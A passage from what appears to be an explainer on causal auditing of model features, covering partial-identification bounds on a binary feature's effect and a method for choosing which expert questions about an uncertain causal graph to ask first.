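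This range contains both the 72 points from changing the scene and the 42 from editing. But for a yes-or-no feature and output, a range calculated this way is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so it can never show that a feature is a driver. Further assumptions narrow it. If vertical bars never turn a positive output negative, the effect is between 0 and 91 points. If nothing hidden confounds the bar and the output, the effect is 80 points, the observed difference. An auditor should report each range with the assumption behind it, and widen the range to allow for the size of the sample.

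Experts can sometimes supply the missing facts, but their time is expensive. *Quantifying a Causal Effect from a CPDAG with Targeted Exogenous Causal Knowledge* (Hadj Ali, Le Biannic and Wuillemin) gives a method for choosing what to ask first. For graphs without hidden variables, the method identifies the undecided edges that can't affect the answer and ranks the rest by how much knowing them would help. In simulations, this greatly reduced the number of questions. The proofs don't cover PAGs, but an auditor can apply the same idea informally. For the vertical bar, it is useful to ask an expert whether anything unrecorded affects both the bar and the output, but not whether circles cause triangles.
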